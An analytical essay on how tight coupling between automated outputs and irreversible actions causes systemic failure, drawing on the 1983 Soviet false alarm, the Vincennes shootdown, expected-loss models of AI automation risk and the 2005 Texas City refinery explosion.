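# Tight coupling between automated outputs and irreversible decisions as a cause of systemic failure

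## The steps from an output to an irreversible action

An automated system's output may be a tank-level reading, a flag marking a benefit claim as suspect, a trade or a command to machinery. The harm a wrong output does depends on the path from output to action, meaning the steps, checks and delays between the output and its consequence. The path is tightly coupled if one step triggers the next with little time, spare capacity or choice between them, and loosely coupled if people can delay, reorder, substitute or stop the steps. Tight coupling matters most when the last step is irreversible, because an error may take effect before anyone can question it. The failure is systemic if the harm spreads past the first error to a whole plant, market, population or network.

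### The false alarm of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983 a Soviet computer reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. It had launched none.

The report came from a new satellite system. The Soviet Union's existing radars detected warheads only once they rose over the horizon, which left its leaders at most about 15 minutes to decide what to do. The satellites could spot the launch itself, which would extend this to perhaps 30 minutes, and the military had brought them into its command system only that year, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, an engineer, commanded the bunker south of Moscow that validated the satellites' warnings. In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled a siren, a red screen with the word "launch" and a reliability rating of "highest".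 The alert had passed 28 or 29 checkpoints, and the system reported four more launches within minutes.

Petrov still doubted the warning because he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of warheads, and these few missiles all seemed to come from a single point. Operators watching the American launch sites by satellite could not confirm a launch. He phoned his superiors and reported a malfunction two minutes after the first signal, according to his account in RIA Novosti's *Неизвестная история человека, который спас мир от ядерной катастрофы* (2026). Then he waited for the radars, which would have picked up real missiles about 18 minutes later. They picked up nothing. He said in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015) that he had been "only 50/50" about his decision.

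The events of that night included each step from an output to an action. The first step was a representation of the world, in this case five missiles in flight. An erroneous representation is an output, or the record behind it, that misdescribes the state of the world. Sunlight probably caused this one. Forden and colleagues worked out that the satellite, the missile field at Malmstrom in Montana and the sun had lined up just as the siren sounded. High clouds could then have reflected sunlight into the infrared sensors, even though the designers had chosen the satellite's shallow viewing angle to prevent this.

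After the representation, Petrov himself was the check. He challenged the output in the strict sense, because he questioned it based on evidence while others could still stop the action.

The point of no return, after which nobody can stop an action or fully undo it, came after Petrov's decision. It was the launch of a retaliatory strike, which no computer could order automatically. Accounts differ on how close the Soviet Union came to launching one. Petrov told the BBC that none of his superiors would have contradicted him if he had passed the alarm on. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and specialist on Russian nuclear forces, said in the Los Angeles Times report that the leadership would have waited for the radars in any case. On a stricter reading of Soviet doctrine, it would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The intended design of the warning system fits Dvorkin's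 view. Podvig (1994), in a history of the Soviet satellites, describes them and the radars as two layers that worked on different physical principles, so that a warning would come from at least two sets of detectors. But the Soviet Union never finished the radar network, so it relied on the satellites more than this design intended. Petrov was probably one safeguard among several, and nobody knows how the others would have worked if he had confirmed the alarm.

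If the path had run to its end, the result would have been a nuclear war. Instead, the error led to feedback, the return of information about an error to people who can correct its source. Some of this feedback worked. Forden and colleagues report that the next year the Soviet Union apparently began to keep a satellite in a second orbit, so that at least one of two viewing angles would always be free of reflections. Feedback worked less well on the human side. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him over his logbook. He believed that the investigators wanted a scapegoat for hardware that the military had rushed into service, and he kept silent for ten years.

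### Coupling and complexity

Petrov had only minutes to decide because missiles cross the Arctic in about half an hour, and no procedure could lengthen their flight time. The American sociologist Charles Perrow put such constraints at the centre of *Normal Accidents* (1984), which made tight coupling a standard idea in the study of accidents.

In Perrow's account, tightly coupled processes are time-dependent and cannot be put on hold until someone attends to them, because the chemicals keep reacting or the aircraft keeps flying. Their steps must happen in a fixed order, and usually only one method reaches the goal. They have little slack, which is the spare time, stock, staff or capacity that lets people pause and check. Their buffers and substitutes have to be designed in beforehand, whereas a loosely coupled organisation can often improvise them by borrowing a colleague from another office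 or leaving the problem until Monday. This last difference is probably the most important for automated outputs, because there will be no time to add a pause after an error has arrived.

Missile warning is an extreme case. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002) argues that the short time available forces the procedures for assessment and decision to be almost automatic, which leaves little or no time to recognise a false alarm. Satellites add minutes of warning, but those minutes come before the radars can detect anything, so only satellite evidence is available during them. A leader who insists on both satellite and radar evidence still has only 15 minutes or less.

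Perrow kept coupling apart from complexity, which concerns how the parts of a system affect one another. In a simple (he wrote "linear") system they interact in expected and visible ways. In a complex one they interact in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot directly see. Any combination of the two properties can occur:

- A dam is tightly coupled and simple. Once a gate gives way, nobody can ask the water to wait, but everyone understands where it is going.
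- A post office is loosely coupled and simple. Letters follow a plain route, and a sack that misses the van can go tomorrow.
- A university is loosely coupled and complex. A change to one department's courses may have odd effects in three others, and there will be a term or two in which to sort them out.
- A nuclear power station is tightly coupled and complex.

Perrow based the last of these on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but a control-room lamp went dark as if it had closed, because the lamp showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. The operators misjudged how much water the reactor held and cut back its emergency cooling.

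Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he thought the structure of the system made them inevitable over time. Small failures combine in a way that nobody understands, and tight coupling spreads the effects before anybody can work out what is happening. He also thought such systems were hard to run, because their complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate and use their judgement, while their tight coupling requires immediate, drilled obedience to a central plan. An organisation cannot easily have both. Researchers still argue about whether the theory predicts which systems fail.

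The distinction between complexity and coupling is useful even to someone who doubts the theory. The alignment of sun, cloud and orbit in 1983 was an example of complexity, and it explains why the output was wrong and why the error was hard to see. Coupling came from the flight time of a missile, which limited how long anyone had to discover the error. Better sensors address the complexity but don't give anyone more time to check the output.

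### Safe commands for the wrong situation

Perrow's accidents start with failures, however small, but Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that an accident can happen without any component failing. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, whether a person or a program, must rely on a model of the process to choose its commands. The model covers the process's current state, how its variables relate, and how it can change from one state to another. Each command changes the process, and feedback from sensors updates the model.

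If feedback is missing, late or misattributed, the controller's model of the process can become inaccurate. The controller still works as its designers intended, but its commands no longer fit the actual state of the process. It may issue an unsafe command, omit a necessary one, issue the right command too early or too late, or stop it too soon. Testing each part separately would not reveal the problem, because no part is broken.

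*Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2022) outlines how the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* came to shoot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The ship's identification system first correctly tagged the approaching airliner as civilian. An operator then forgot to reset the system's range before the second reading, so it picked up an aircraft standing on a nearby Iranian base and returned "military". No equipment malfunctioned. The crew now believed a military aircraft was closing on them, so they saw firing as defensive. The missile killed 290 people.

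The operator made a mistake, so this is not a pure case of a system failing while every part worked. But more reliable hardware would have delivered the same wrong tag. The remedy had to be something that could have corrected the crew's understanding of the situation before they fired.

### Evidence that can defeat an output

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp call such a corrective a defeater, a term from the theory of knowledge. They use the philosophers John Pollock and Joseph Cruz's distinction between two kinds. An undercutting defeater is evidence that the system is unreliable in this case. On the *Vincennes*, a warning that nobody had reset the range would have been one. A rebutting defeater is independent evidence that the output is wrong, such as the schedule of commercial flights, which listed Flight 655.

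The difference has a mathematical form, which they borrow from Matthew Kotzen. Let H be the claim that an attack is under way and E the alarm. The support that E gives to H is

log [ p(E | H) / p(E | not-H) ],

which measures how much likelier the alarm is in a real attack than on a quiet night. An undercutting defeater shrinks this quantity. A rebutting defeater makes H less probable by itself, and also makes it less probable than it was on the alarm alone.

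Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in 10,000, and that the satellites raise an alarm in 99 per cent of real attacks and on 0.1 per cent of quiet nights. The ratio inside the brackets is then 990, but an alarm raises the probability of attack to only about 9 per cent because attacks are so rare. Now suppose Petrov learns that the satellite is pointed straight at reflected sunlight, a condition that produces false alarms 30 per cent of the time. This undercuts the alarm, reducing the ratio to 3.3 and the probability to about 1 in 3,000, although he has learnt nothing about American missiles. Suppose instead that he learns nothing about the sunlight, but the radars show an empty sky at a time when they would detect 95 per cent of real attacks. If they show an empty sky on 99 per cent of quiet nights, this rebuts the alarm, reducing the probability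 from 9 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

The radar calculation is valid only if the radars do not share the satellites' errors, so an independent check has to avoid the data, the sensor and the logic that produced the output. The 28 or 29 checkpoints probably all worked on the signal from one satellite. If so, a single patch of glare could cause the alert to pass every one of them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for the same reason.

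In the first minutes of a flight, the missiles would still have been below the radars' horizon, so the screens would have been empty whether or not the attack was real. Empty screens therefore had a likelihood ratio of one and were not evidence either way. Petrov gave the lack of radar confirmation as one of his reasons, but the radars, his best independent check, had not yet produced any evidence when he picked up the phone. He was relying on weaker material. His distrust of the new system undercut the warning, and the strangeness of starting a war with five missiles rebutted it.

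Four years earlier, US procedure had made a false alarm easier to refute. In November 1979, someone at the Cheyenne Mountain control centre in Colorado mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated a massive Soviet strike, and missile crews strapped themselves in. According to Forden and colleagues, US leaders then viewed the raw data from the early-warning satellites, a standard part of threat assessment, and saw no launches. Under the Soviet protocol in 1983, the duty officer was supposed to decide based on the computer readouts, and human observers had only a supporting role, so Petrov had to depart from his instructions to use what the observers told him.

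An independent check must also be able to test the claim in question. In January 1995, Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket whose flight resembled that of an American submarine-launched Trident missile. Russia's satellites could confirm that nothing had been launched from the missile fields in the continental United States, but they could not cover the oceans from which Tridents would come. Forden and colleagues suggest that this gap may explain why the Russian leadership reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert.

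Evidence for checking an output can also exist and still be hard to use. An operator on the *Vincennes* consulted the flight schedule, but the ship's sharp turns sent the papers flying and the area's four time zones confused him. A display far from the one the crew were watching showed that the aircraft was climbing, which an attacker would not have been doing. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp call users epistemically dependent on a system to the degree that they have difficulty verifying its outputs independently. Explaining how the system works does not necessarily reduce this dependence. A user can completely understand an algorithm that decides by tossing a coin and still not know whether a particular output is right.

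They concede that each defeater takes time to weigh, that some will cast doubt on correct outputs, and that users who must handle conflicting signals may make worse decisions than before. They suggest that the threshold for showing a defeater should probably vary with the stakes. That seems right, but it is hard to apply in tightly coupled systems, where high stakes and short deadlines often come together.

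### Paths without an audit

An audit is an examination of whether outputs and checks are sound, carried out by someone other than the operator. A path is unaudited if it has no independent check before the action and leaves no usable record afterwards. A wrong output on such a path goes through unchecked, and the same fault can recur because no record shows that the output was wrong.

To let an outsider reconstruct a decision, a record must show what the output was, what data it rested on, who or what checked it and when, and how things turned out. The public record of the 1983 alarm falls well short of this. Petrov did not fill in his log during the alarm, according to RIA Novosti, and the published accounts disagree on basic points, such as whether he decided after two minutes or five and whether the wait for confirmation lasted 18 minutes or 23. Forden and colleagues could say only that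 the warnings had possibly gone to the General Staff automatically, which they inferred from Petrov's memory that officers there were calling him for information. It is still uncertain whether the warnings did, and this is the most important fact for anyone who wants to know how many safeguards remained that night.

Ordinary office software can lack both an independent check on its outputs and a record of its errors. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp discuss HireVue, a company whose system scores recorded job interviews. Recruiters can in principle check a score by watching the recording, but their employers seldom give them the time. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even against other evidence, may weaken the check further. Recruiters learn a little about the people they let through to the next round and nothing about the good candidates whom the system wrongly turned away.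 The firm may therefore be unable to tell how often the system wrongly rejects people, even if it keeps a complete file of scores and decisions.

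## The time available to catch an error before it causes harm

Extra time to check an output would help Petrov or HireVue's recruiters by an amount that depends on how long an error takes to find. A simple model shows this relationship.

Suppose an automated system produces a wrong output and the action follows after a fixed delay of T minutes. Someone is checking for errors and needs 20 minutes on average to find one. The actual time varies from case to case. The simplest assumption is that it follows an exponential distribution, which means that the chance of finding the error in the next minute stays the same however long the search has already lasted. The probability of finding the error before the action is then

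1 − exp(−T/20).

A delay of 5 minutes gives about a 22 per cent chance of catching the error, 20 minutes gives 63 per cent, and 60 minutes gives 95 per cent. Reaching 99 per cent takes 92 minutes, so going from 95 to 99 per cent takes about half as long as reaching 95 per cent.

The chance of catching an error in time depends only on the ratio of the delay before harm to the average detection time, so halving the detection time to 10 minutes helps as much as doubling the delay. In tightly coupled systems, the delay is often physically fixed, as with the flight time of a missile, and the only way to improve the ratio is to detect errors faster.

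Stopping the action also takes time. If a clerk needs 3 minutes to reach the person who can cancel a payment, a 5-minute delay leaves only 2 minutes for finding the error, and the chance of catching it in time falls from 22 per cent to under 10. With a one-hour delay, the same 3 minutes reduce the chance only from 95 per cent to 94.

Nuclear engineers also subtract the time needed to fix an error from the time left before it causes damage. *Recovery Actions in PRA for the Risk Methods Integration and Evaluation Program* (Whitehead, 1987), a report for the US nuclear regulator, describes a case in which a reactor has lost its high-pressure water supply and a valve on the low-pressure supply fails to open. The core will escape damage if water returns within 80 minutes. A worker may need 10 minutes to walk to the valve and 5 to open it by hand, so the control-room crew has 65 minutes to work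 out that someone must go.

### Measured detection times

Whitehead also had data on how long such a diagnosis takes, from researchers who had timed control-room crews in simulated accidents based on the LaSalle nuclear plant. The times fitted a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. This distribution differs from the exponential model in ways that affect how much a delay helps.

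In one set of 63 observations, crews had to operate a system by hand before the automatic controls activated. On the fitted curve, 67 per cent of crews had not made the diagnosis after 1 minute, 12 per cent after 5, 2.8 per cent after 10 and 1 per cent after 15. An exponential curve with the same average, about two and a half minutes, would give 67, 14, 1.9 and 0.3 per cent. The exponential curve is close for the first few minutes but then underestimates the share of crews without a diagnosis, because a few crews take far longer than average.

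A different task shows the opposite problem. When the high-pressure systems were unavailable, crews took about 9 minutes on average to realise that they should switch to low-pressure ones. An exponential curve with that average would have 42 per cent of crews succeeding within 5 minutes. On Whitehead's curve, only 2 per cent succeed by then, but about 95 per cent do by 14 minutes. A 5-minute delay would therefore catch almost no errors of this kind, while extending it to 14 minutes would catch most of them. The curve rests on only ten observations, but its lower 95 per cent confidence limit for the share of crews still without a diagnosis at 5 minutes is 77 per cent, well above the 58 per cent that the exponential model predicts.

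These figures come from trained crews facing an obvious emergency in a simulator, where they probably expected something to go wrong. A clerk checking routine payments has no such warning, so the figures are a poor guide to how long the clerk would take to notice an error. The shapes of the curves are more useful because they show that an average detection time is not enough to choose a delay.

Extra time may also stop helping altogether. Whitehead advised analysts not to extend the curves beyond his tables, partly because a crew that has missed the right action for an hour may have overlooked it or may already be busy with a different one. The exponential model does not account for this, since it gives a checker who has found nothing after three hours the same chance of success in the next minute as one who has just started.

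The delay can also vary. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes a more recent project, funded by the US regulator, that asked experts how to determine the probability that the time an operator requires exceeds the time available. Both times vary, and *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024) warns that a single figure for the time required can mask the risk from differences between crews and plant conditions. In the simple model, a path that always leaves 30 minutes catches 78 per cent of errors. A path that leaves 5 minutes half the time and 55 minutes the other half has the same average delay but catches only 58 per cent.

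### Errors that only the consequence reveals

All these calculations apply only if evidence of the error exists before the action. If the error can be detected only from its consequences, delaying the action doesn't help. An employer could delay every HireVue rejection for a month and still not learn which of the rejected candidates would have done the job well.

Most systems probably produce a mixture of errors. If q is the share that leave evidence someone could find in time, the probability of catching an error becomes

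q × [1 − exp(−T/20)].

If q, the largest share of errors that any delay could catch, is 40 per cent, an hour's delay catches 38 per cent, and waiting longer adds at most 2 percentage points. An organisation that already waits an hour should therefore spend its money on a new source of evidence, such as an independent check.

Evidence may also arrive late, as it did from the radars in 1983, and it is no use if the delay ends too soon. In the model, the clock starts when the evidence arrives, not when the system produces the output.

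Misleading information about a malfunction can be worse than no information. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, note that an AI system that reports only that it has malfunctioned is easier to fix than one that gives misleading information. They cite two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island whose conflicting readings added to the operators' confusion. If a misleading display doubles the average detection time from 20 minutes to 40, operators catch 78 per cent of errors during an hour's delay instead of 95 per cent.

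### How many wrong actions happen before a stop

The model so far concerns one output and one action. Many automated systems repeat the same mistake until someone halts them, and then the harm depends on volume:

wrong actions = actions per minute × share that are wrong × minutes to detect and halt.

A hypothetical payment system makes 200 payments a minute, and a new fault makes 2 per cent of them wrong. Staff need 20 minutes on average to notice the fault and 5 more to shut the system down. By then it has made 200 × 0.02 × 25 = 100 wrong payments. In the same 25 minutes, a clerk who made one payment a minute with the same error rate would have made 0.5 wrong payments on average.

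Suppose the company now holds every payment for 25 minutes before releasing it, so that staff can still cancel it. Detecting the fault and halting the system also takes 25 minutes on average, but a hold that only matches the average response time is too short. If detection times follow the exponential distribution, some will be much longer than the 20-minute mean, and an average of about 29 wrong payments will still go out per fault.

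High volume can produce evidence of an error faster. If one wrong payment in 50 leads to an immediate complaint, about 50 wrong payments will precede the first complaint whether the system is fast or slow. But a faster system makes more wrong payments after the complaint, while staff read it and work out how to turn the system off. At 20,000 payments a minute, an error rate of 2% adds 400 wrong payments for every minute this takes. For very fast systems, the time needed to halt may therefore deserve more attention than the time needed to notice the error.

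### Srivastava and Sah's formula for expected loss

A delay affects how often a wrong output leads to an action. To judge whether it is worth having, an organisation also needs to know how often the outputs are wrong and how much the resulting harm costs. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, combine the three in one formula:

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H].

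E[Loss] is the average loss per decision. P(F) is the probability that the system fails, for instance by producing a wrong output. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm at automation level A. E[S | H] is the average severity of the harm when it happens, in money or another unit.

Srivastava and Sah set the automation level, which runs from 0 to 1, equal to the highest of three scores. These measure how far the system decides by itself, how hard it is for people to override it, and how slowly they detect its failures. Using the highest score reflects the idea that one weak point can be enough. A system whose every output needs a manager's approval still has a high automation level if nobody can detect its failures for weeks.

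The formula follows from the rules of probability under three assumptions: no loss occurs without harm, no harm occurs without a failure, and the failure rate does not depend on the level of automation. Srivastava and Sah concede that the third may not hold. A company that automates heavily might test its software more thoroughly because the stakes are higher, or less thoroughly because nobody expects to step in.

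Their main result concerns the middle term. Let U be the event that a failed output is executed. If harm requires execution, and execution always leads to harm, then

P(H | F, A) = P(U | F, A),

so the probability that a failure spreads into harm equals the probability that someone or something carries it out. This is useful because designers can influence execution directly, through approval steps, overrides and switches that halt the system. It also connects the formula to the detection model. If a delay of T minutes is the only safeguard, the probability of execution is exp(−T/20), which is 78 per cent for a 5-minute delay and 5 per cent for an hour.

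Srivastava and Sah illustrate the formula with a lender that uses AI to decide 1,000 credit applications a month. The system fails on 3 per cent of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000 in fines, legal costs and lost reputation. With high automation, 85 per cent of failures go through, so the expected loss per decision is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275. With human review, only 15 per cent go through and the expected loss falls to $225. Review therefore reduces expected losses by $1.05 million a month, while the reviewers cost $100,000.

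Every input here is an assumption, as Srivastava and Sah acknowledge by calling the example stylised. On these figures, the reviewers would cover their cost even if they reduced the share of failures that go through only from 85 per cent to 78, so the case for review does not require very effective reviewers. It is more sensitive to the assumed average harm of $50,000. If that were $5,000, the monthly saving would be $105,000, barely more than the reviewers cost. The example also sends only approvals above $10,000 to the reviewers, yet credits them with catching 85 per cent of all failures, including those on smaller loans and on applications that the system wrongly refused.

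The only attempt to measure the effect of automation with this formula is a workshop paper, *Quantifying Automation Risk in Financial AI*. It applies the formula to 203 finance incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. It sorts the incidents by keywords and finds that failures were 5.76 times more likely to cause harm in highly automated systems than in human-supervised ones. The confidence interval runs from 1.53 to 8.37, so the effect could be modest or very large.

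The database is also a poor sample for estimating P(H | F, A), which is a share of all failures, because failures that somebody caught in time seldom make the news. It probably omits more of the harmless failures of supervised systems, which would make supervision look worse than it is. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, by Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, finds that such databases rely on volunteers and news reports and systematically overlook incidents in algorithmic trading, where automation is very high. The result is some evidence that automation makes failures more harmful, but it cannot be used to estimate the 85 and 15 per cent in the credit example.

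### Reversal and the missing term

The assumption that harm is certain once a failed output is executed leaves out reversal. A bank can recall some payments and a lender can correct a refused application. If r is the probability that someone fully reverses an executed action before it causes a loss, the middle term should be

P(H | F, A) = P(U | F, A) × (1 − r).

Srivastava and Sah's proof includes this factor as the probability of harm given execution, which they set to 1. That value is correct for a missile launch, because r is zero, but it may be far too high for credit decisions. If the lender could reverse 60 per cent of its executed errors, the expected loss would be $510 per decision with high automation and $90 with review. Review would then save $420 per decision instead of $1,050.

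Reversal has a cost of its own, which the full version of the formula has to include. If reversing an action costs c on average, then

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(U | F, A) × [(1 − r) × E[S | H] + r × c].

If the formula counts a reversed error as a low-severity harm, it can't show whether a loss was small because errors did little damage or because staff repaired them. A manager deciding whether to pay for a repair team needs to know which. Counting reversed errors this way would preserve the original assumption, and the total would be the same if the severity figure were lowered to match. A period of reversibility also gives people a chance to correct errors that become apparent only after a decision takes effect, which a delay beforehand cannot do.

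### The trading calculation

Srivastava and Sah also apply the formula to the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in about 45 minutes in 2012 after it deployed faulty software. They set this loss equal to P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million, where 0.9 is the firm's automation level and $500 million is its estimated maximum exposure. This gives a P(F) of 0.98, so they conclude that the deployment was almost certain to fail.

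The calculation treats Knight's actual loss as an expected loss, which is an average over every occasion when a failure could have happened, including the many when none did. This amounts to assuming that the failure was nearly certain. Knight's loss shows how severe a failure could be but gives almost no information about how likely it was.

The Knight calculation also treats the automation level of 0.9 as a probability, when it is an index built from three scores. In the credit example, an automation level of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of 0.85 that a failure goes through. Using 0.85 in the Knight calculation gives a P(F) of 1.04, which is more than a probability can be. The calculation also uses a maximum, $500 million, where it should use an average.

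Srivastava and Sah estimate what better oversight would have saved. They assume human approval for unusual orders and a switch that halts trading within 5 minutes, and model both by lowering the probability of harm to 0.15 while leaving the severity at $500 million. But the switch would still allow up to 5 minutes of bad trades, so under the volume formula it should lower the severity instead. If Knight had lost money at a constant rate, a halt after 5 minutes instead of 45 would have reduced the loss to about $49 million.

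More generally, the time to detect and halt a failure affects both the probability of harm and its size, so separate teams cannot manage the three terms as independently as it might seem. Srivastava and Sah recognise this for AI agents, which carry out sequences of actions by themselves, because an agent's errors can compound over several steps before anyone notices.

### Where to spend the money

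Srivastava and Sah conclude that organisations spend too much on making models accurate and too little on oversight, especially in highly automated systems. Their own scenarios are hard to reconcile with this advice. In the Knight case, they calculate that better oversight would have cut the expected loss by 83 per cent, to $74 million, while better testing would have cut it by 90 per cent, to $45 million.

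These two figures don't establish whether testing or oversight is more effective, because both depend on how much improvement Srivastava and Sah assumed. They assumed that testing would cut the probability of failure almost tenfold, from 0.98 to 0.1, but that oversight would cut the probability of harm only sixfold, from 0.9 to 0.15. Expected loss is calculated by multiplying these probabilities, so cutting either one by the same proportion would save the same amount. On their numbers, doing both would reduce the expected loss to $7.5 million.

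The advice also rests on a misreading of the formula. Because the terms multiply, reducing one matters more when the other is large. When P(H | F, A) is high, most failures go through to execution, so each failure that testing prevents avoids more expected harm. Srivastava and Sah's equation for the best division of a budget includes this weighting, yet they infer from it that a high P(H | F, A) should move money towards oversight.

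In the credit example with high automation, lowering the failure rate by one percentage point, from 3 per cent to 2, saves $425 per decision. Lowering the share of failures that go through by one point, from 85 per cent to 84, saves $15. This comparison overstates the advantage of testing, since the first change eliminates a third of all failures and the second stops only one more in every hundred. The better investment depends on what each change costs, which Srivastava and Sah have not measured. *Quantifying Automation Risk in Financial AI* gives returns on oversight in the Knight case that range from 0.8 to 11.7 times, depending on the parameters.

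Oversight may still deserve more money than it gets. A stronger argument for it is that a halt works even on faults nobody foresaw, which testers cannot look for. Perrow's account of complex systems gives good reason to expect such faults. The formula uses a single number for all failures, so it cannot reflect this argument.

### When an average misleads

Even a correct expected loss can be a poor guide if errors happen together. In the credit example, high automation produces an average of 25.5 harmful failures a month. If failures are independent, most months will be close to that average, and the lender can budget for $1.275 million a month. But suppose the failures all come from one data feed, which is sound in 97 months out of 100 and corrupts every application in the other 3. The average monthly loss is still $1.275 million, but the lender loses nothing in almost every month and $42.5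 million in a bad one.

Hatmi (2026), in *The Flattening*, describes how organisations whose staff all rely on the same AI have low losses in normal quarters and very high losses in a crisis, so almost no quarter has losses near the average. A small lender with this pattern could pass every monthly review of its expected loss and then go bankrupt in the first bad month. When harm is irreversible, the size of the worst case may matter more than the average, because there may be no later months in which to recover.

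*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) proposes a method that can represent such dependence. It divides a process into stages and gives each stage its own distribution of failures and losses. Markov chains, in which the chance of the next event depends on the current state, link one failure to the next. Copulas, which join separate distributions into a joint one, describe how losses vary together. Where data are scarce, the method uses distributions from comparable processes.

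Borrowing detection times from another process is risky if people find errors differently there. Whitehead's two curves differ greatly, even though both describe tasks in a single control room. An organisation could instead measure its own detection times by planting known errors in a test copy of its system and recording how long staff take to find and stop them. The resulting curve would replace the assumed 20 minutes and let the organisation estimate how many failures would get through at any given delay.

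## Alarms that depend on the same faulty measurement

Extra time helps only if someone has evidence that something is wrong. In two accidents in 2005, at an oil refinery in Texas and a fuel depot in England, operators had hours to notice that a vessel was overfilling. Both vessels had several alarms, but some relied on the same faulty gauge as the operators' display, and the separate backups also failed.

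### The overfilled tower at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery restarted a 170-foot distillation tower after a month of maintenance. The tower separated light hydrocarbons from heavy ones, and the startup procedure called for about 6.5 feet of liquid at the bottom. This account comes from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

The level transmitter that sent readings to the control room covered only a 5-foot span, from about 4 to 9 feet above the base of the tower. One alarm used the transmitter's reading and sounded at 72 per cent of the span, or 7.6 feet. A second alarm had its own switch, separate from the transmitter, and should have sounded at 7.9 feet. The tower also had a sight glass for checking the liquid level by eye, but residue had made it unreadable for years.

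Operators had reported that the transmitter was inaccurate, but supervisors postponed the repair until after the startup because the schedule left too little time. For the same reason, a supervisor told technicians the day before to stop checking the alarms. He then initialled the startup form to show that the checks were complete.

The night crew began filling the tower at 2:15 a.m. The first alarm sounded at 3:09 and stayed on for the rest of the day, but the second never sounded. The operator continued until the transmitter read 99 per cent. This was common practice, since the level usually dropped once the liquid began to circulate, and the furnace would shut down if it dropped too far. The displayed reading corresponded to just under 9 feet of liquid, but the tower held about 13.

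The day crew resumed at 9:51 a.m., pumping liquid into the tower at about 20,000 barrels a day. The control-room operator, who was also running two other units, kept the outlet valve closed because he understood that he should not send the heavy product to storage. For the next three hours, liquid entered the tower and little or none flowed out.

| Time | Transmitter reading | Level implied by the reading | Actual level |
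|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

At 12:41 p.m. the crew noticed high pressure in the tower. They blamed overheating, which had caused high pressure in earlier startups, and vented some gas. The operator was also concerned that no heavy product was leaving, so he began to open the outlet valve. Liquid flowed out at 12:59. Opening the valve was the right action, but it came so late that it made the overflow worse. The hot liquid passed through a heat exchanger on its way out and warmed the incoming feed, so the contents of the tower expanded faster.

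At 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled over the top of the tower into a pipe that ran down its side. The weight of the liquid in the pipe opened three relief valves, which led to a drum with a stack open to the air. The drum's high-level alarm also failed. The operator noticed that it was silent and went on treating the problem as trapped gas. Flammable liquid then shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited at 1:20. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead were contractors in or near work trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

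### Why the reading fell as the tower filled

The transmitter inferred the height of the liquid from the weight of a solid body, called a displacer, that hung in it. As the liquid rose, it supported more of the displacer's weight, and the instrument converted this buoyancy into a level. Once the liquid covered the displacer completely, a further rise had no effect on the reading, which could change only if the liquid's density changed.

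The U.S. Chemical Safety Board tested the transmitter after the accident. Its results fit a simple proportion for a fully covered displacer:

reading = 100% × (specific gravity ÷ 0.705),

where specific gravity is the density of the liquid relative to water. At 300°F, the temperature at the base of the tower when it overflowed, the liquid had a specific gravity of about 0.55. The formula then gives 78 per cent, which is what the display showed at 1:04 p.m. For most of the morning the transmitter was in effect a crude thermometer. It would have given the same reading with 10 feet of hot liquid in the tower as with 150.

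The figure of 0.705 was a calibration error. The data sheet that technicians should have used to set the transmitter dated from 1975, when the tower processed a different fluid. It was in an engineer's office, and technicians did not normally receive it. A correct setting would probably have kept the reading at or near 100 per cent. The operator still would not have known how high the liquid was, but the level would not have appeared to fall.

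He had good reasons to believe the level was falling. Liquid normally spread from the tower into pipes and heat exchangers when circulation began, and nobody had told him that the night crew had already filled these. The first alarm was very weak evidence of danger because it sounded in most startups, nearly all of which ended safely. The level had gone above the transmitter's range in 15 of the previous 19.

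The night crew had filled the tower to a reading of 99 per cent, and a working switch would have sounded the second alarm at 78. The alarm's silence seemed to confirm that the level had dropped, but it should have suggested that the alarm was broken and that its silence was not evidence about the level. The operator could not have worked this out, because BP had not given the alarm's set-point in the procedure, the control-system data or the training material.

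### Evidence that did not depend on the transmitter

The operator could have found the error by comparing how much liquid went into the tower with how much came out. The tower held about 910 gallons per foot of height. A feed of 20,000 barrels a day is 35,000 gallons an hour, enough to raise the level 38 feet an hour. Starting from 13 feet at 9:51, this calculation gives a level of 68 feet at 11:16, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board later calculated 67 feet. After that, the calculation underestimates the level because it ignores the expansion of the heated liquid.

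The outflow meter was also wrong. It showed about 4,100 barrels a day leaving when there was probably no flow. But even an operator who trusted this figure would have calculated that the level was rising by about 31 feet an hour. This kind of check is useful because it can reveal a large error even when one of its inputs is faulty.

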